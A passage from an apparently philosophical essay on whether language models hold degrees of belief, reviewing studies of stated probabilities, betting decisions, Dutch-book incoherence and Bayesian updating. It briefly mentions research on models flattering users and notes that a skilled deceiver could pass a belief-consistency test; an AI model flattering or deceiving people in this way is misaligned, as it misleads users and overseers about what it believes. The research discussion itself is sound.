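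Keeling and Street use the example of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "Sure" 0.15, "No" 0.20 and "Probably" 0.10. Counting only "Yes" gives a degree of belief of 0.55, and adding "Sure" raises it to 0.70. Dividing 0.70 by the total probability of the definite answers, 0.90, gives about 0.78. They reject all three methods. The last one ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and they see no obvious way to combine a 10% probability of saying "Probably" with a 70% probability of saying yes. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

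Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how predictable the choice of words is. If the odds of "Yes" against "No" are 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are 16 to 1 at 0.5 and 2 to 1 at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using 1, the usual value in training, but they still want a reason to think that the frequency of an answer reflects a belief. They also distrust a single stated confidence, because the model selects those words partly by chance. This objection is weaker because, as they acknowledge, people asked twice may also give slightly different figures.

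Not every scientist who attributes beliefs to language models means it literally. *BASIL* (2025), a study of whether models flatter their users, uses "beliefs" only for the probability estimates that models give when asked, and does not assume that these match any inner state. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions of this kind. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model, strictly speaking, is just a function from text to next-word probabilities, and that the concept of belief is tied to behaviour. On his approach, it makes more sense to ask whether the larger system that converses and acts has beliefs than to ask this about the function inside it.

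The best reply to Keeling and Street is to use several measures together. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed that a belief should meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The use condition means that what we call the model's belief should help guide what it does. Keeling and Street set the behavioural reading aside partly because researchers were citing reports and answer counts instead of choices, but researchers have since studied the choices.

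### Whether a model bets as it speaks

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for every case, three to get a probability in some form and 13 to get a decision. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and then used it to predict the rest.

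When Smolin and Wilder ranked cases by the inferred beliefs of the most capable models, they put between 80% and 95% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get half. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of that predictive power.

They also described the same decision as a bet that wins two points if a patient is ill and loses one if she isn't, as a test where missing an illness is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as an instruction to act when the probability of illness is above 33%. All three put the threshold for acting at about 1/3. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in this way, came closest to using the same threshold throughout. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt called the action a bet. A person who dislikes gambling might do the same, so this alone doesn't show that the weaker models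 had no beliefs.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for information that a model uses but leaves out of its stated probability. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of heart disease for two groups of patients but diagnoses it only in the first. If the disease is more common in the first group, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability does not. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. One of their tests found extra information in the decisions of every model on every task. Using the decisions as well as the stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama, but only about 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with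 more reasoning.

Yamin and colleagues say that a model that passed the test would have acted like some nearly rational agent who really held the stated probability, but that a good enough deceiver could do the same.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) first records a model's stated confidence in an answer and later lets the model decline the question, as Hampton's monkeys could. The stated confidence tracked the model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness. This is a problem for users who want reliable answers, but for a personalist it is some evidence that the stated figure expresses a degree of belief, because a belief should guide its holder even when it is wrong.

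Other measures agree less well. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared three of them in a smaller model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. The researchers asked the model to state its confidence in an answer, recorded the probability it gave to the word "True" when asked to check the answer, and counted how often it repeated the answer in 16 attempts. The first two measures were nearly always close to 1, even for rival answers to the same question. The probabilities of rival answers should add up to no more than 1, but the stated confidences exceeded that total by about 5 on average, and the "True" probabilities by about 4.

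The shares of repeated answers add up to 1 automatically, but they can be incoherent in another way. A question such as "Where was this film's director born?" takes two steps. Supplying the director's name leaves only one, so confidence should not fall, but it did in 31% of cases. Matta and colleagues conclude that such figures can't be read as coherent probabilities, though they accept that the measure may be at fault rather than the model's beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results are more favourable partly because they studied stronger models, compared statements with decisions and did not use next-word probabilities.

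### Making book against a model

In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models gave incoherent probabilities for simple pairs of events. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from 15 newer models. They showed each model 60 days of a share's returns and asked 14 related questions about the next day, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a small loss, 0.3833 for a small gain, and 0.8167 for one or the other. A bettor could buy the first two bets from the model for a total of 0.7833 and sell it the third for 0.8167, keeping about 0.033 whatever happened. Over three bets of one unit each, the sure profit is about 0.011 per unit staked.

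The average sure profit ranged from 0.002 per unit for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, although the models' forecasts were about equally accurate. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random slips don't explain its result. Its incoherence increased when the prompt included the remark "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and much more when the person asking mentioned a gut feeling of 70%.

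It isn't obvious that anyone was incoherent here. If one person prices rain at 0.60 and another prices no rain at 0.55, neither has made a mistake, even though a bookmaker could profit by betting against both. The sessions ran the same model but shared no memory. If the model is the holder, it broke the addition rule, but if each session is a separate holder, each gave only one price, so none broke it.

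Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case along five separate lines, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Answers from one line helped predict decisions on another, though usually less well than answers from the same line did. This is some evidence that part of what looks like a belief belongs to the model in general, and part depends on the reasoning in a particular session.

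A coherent holder should also not expect to change her mind in a particular direction. The rain bettor will move to 0.80 if the barometer falls and to 0.30 if it doesn't. She gives a fall a probability of 0.60, so the average of her possible new opinions is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60, which is her opinion now. Yamin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their medical tasks. Each model usually failed it by more than a simple statistical program did, and the models whose decisions best matched their statements did not reliably do better.

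### Whether models mend a conflict

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence fell to about the size of rounding errors. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) also distinguish the two ways of asking in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, which tests coherence on questions about future political, economic and social events. They treat coherence within one conversation as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate conversations.

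*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that a model shown all the possible answers together can make its numbers add up "via simple arithmetic". The bettor's spreadsheet did that too, but the bettor does more when she corrects her conflicting prices, because she has a reason for changing one rather than another. To resolve a conflict for a reason, a model would have to work out which number it had better grounds for.

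Filbry and colleagues also tested how models learn from evidence. In one test, the model had to identify a protein from a set of invented classes, using the results of invented experiments, so that it couldn't rely on anything it had read. Models generally broke Bayes's rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. They calculated the exact probabilities when there was an exact formula, and otherwise came close by writing and running code.

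However, the experimenters supplied the starting probabilities. The test shows that a model can calculate what anyone with those probabilities should conclude, which is the job of Jaynes's robot. It doesn't show that the model expects anything itself. A student can likewise solve a problem about a loaded die without believing that there is one.

None of these experiments gives a model two of its own conflicting prices and records how it responds. An experimenter could do this by adapting the test with the chimpanzee's tokens. She would collect prices of 0.60 for rain and 0.55 for no rain in separate sessions, show both to the model, and ask it to reconsider. If it only divided each price by their total, it would be doing only what the spreadsheet does. If it kept 0.60 because the barometer reading supported it, and lowered the other price to 0.40, it would be much more like the bettor. She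 could then reword the questions, or add new evidence about the barometer, to check whether the reason it gave affected its prices.

She should also ask again in a new session. Unless someone has retrained the model or saved notes from the discussion, the model will probably give 0.60 and 0.55 again. In that case, only the session would have corrected its beliefs. Similarly, if a person forgot every correction overnight, we would still say that she had corrected herself during the day.

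### When nothing is at stake

On a behavioural view, the strongest models already have degrees of belief, at least in the kinds of case that Smolin and Wilder tested. One number predicts both what they state and what they choose, which is better evidence than we have for most animals. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. But that sceptic has given up the behavioural view and needs another account of what belief requires.

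Someone who looks for beliefs in inner states has less evidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates probabilities from the activity inside a model as it processes statements. These probabilities were rarely coherent, but most needed only modest changes to become so. Unlike the stone's interpretation map, this method can find a conflict, so it is a test. The study still describes its figures as estimates of how far the model's internal representations support a claim, not direct observations of a degree of belief.

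On the evidential view of probability, the filter's 93% and a model's forecast can both be correct if they match what the evidence supports, whether or not the filter or the model believes them. On Williamson's account, a model has evidence of its own only if it knows something, and measuring its coherence can't establish that it does.

A strict personalist should consider language models stronger candidates for holding probabilities than ants or dogs, because a model can state the addition rule, apply it to its own answers and give reasons for changing them. But it learned from text in which people do the same, so its words are weaker evidence of a struggle with its own beliefs than the same words would be from Savage. The missing experiment on conflicting prices would help, because it would test whether the model's reasons affect its later choices.

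A QBist cannot learn from experiments of this kind whether the results of its bets matter to the model. When a prompt offers two points for a correct bet, the model doesn't keep the points or lose anything without them. Yamin and colleagues make no assumption about what a model wants, partly because it is hard to offer a model a credible reward. Training does change a model that scores badly, but a model can be changed without having anything to lose. Experimenters could make a model's access to computing time depend on its bets. If it then bet more carefully, they would learn that its behaviour responds to the stakes, as a thermostat responds to the cold, but they would still need a reason to think that losing the computing time was bad for the model.
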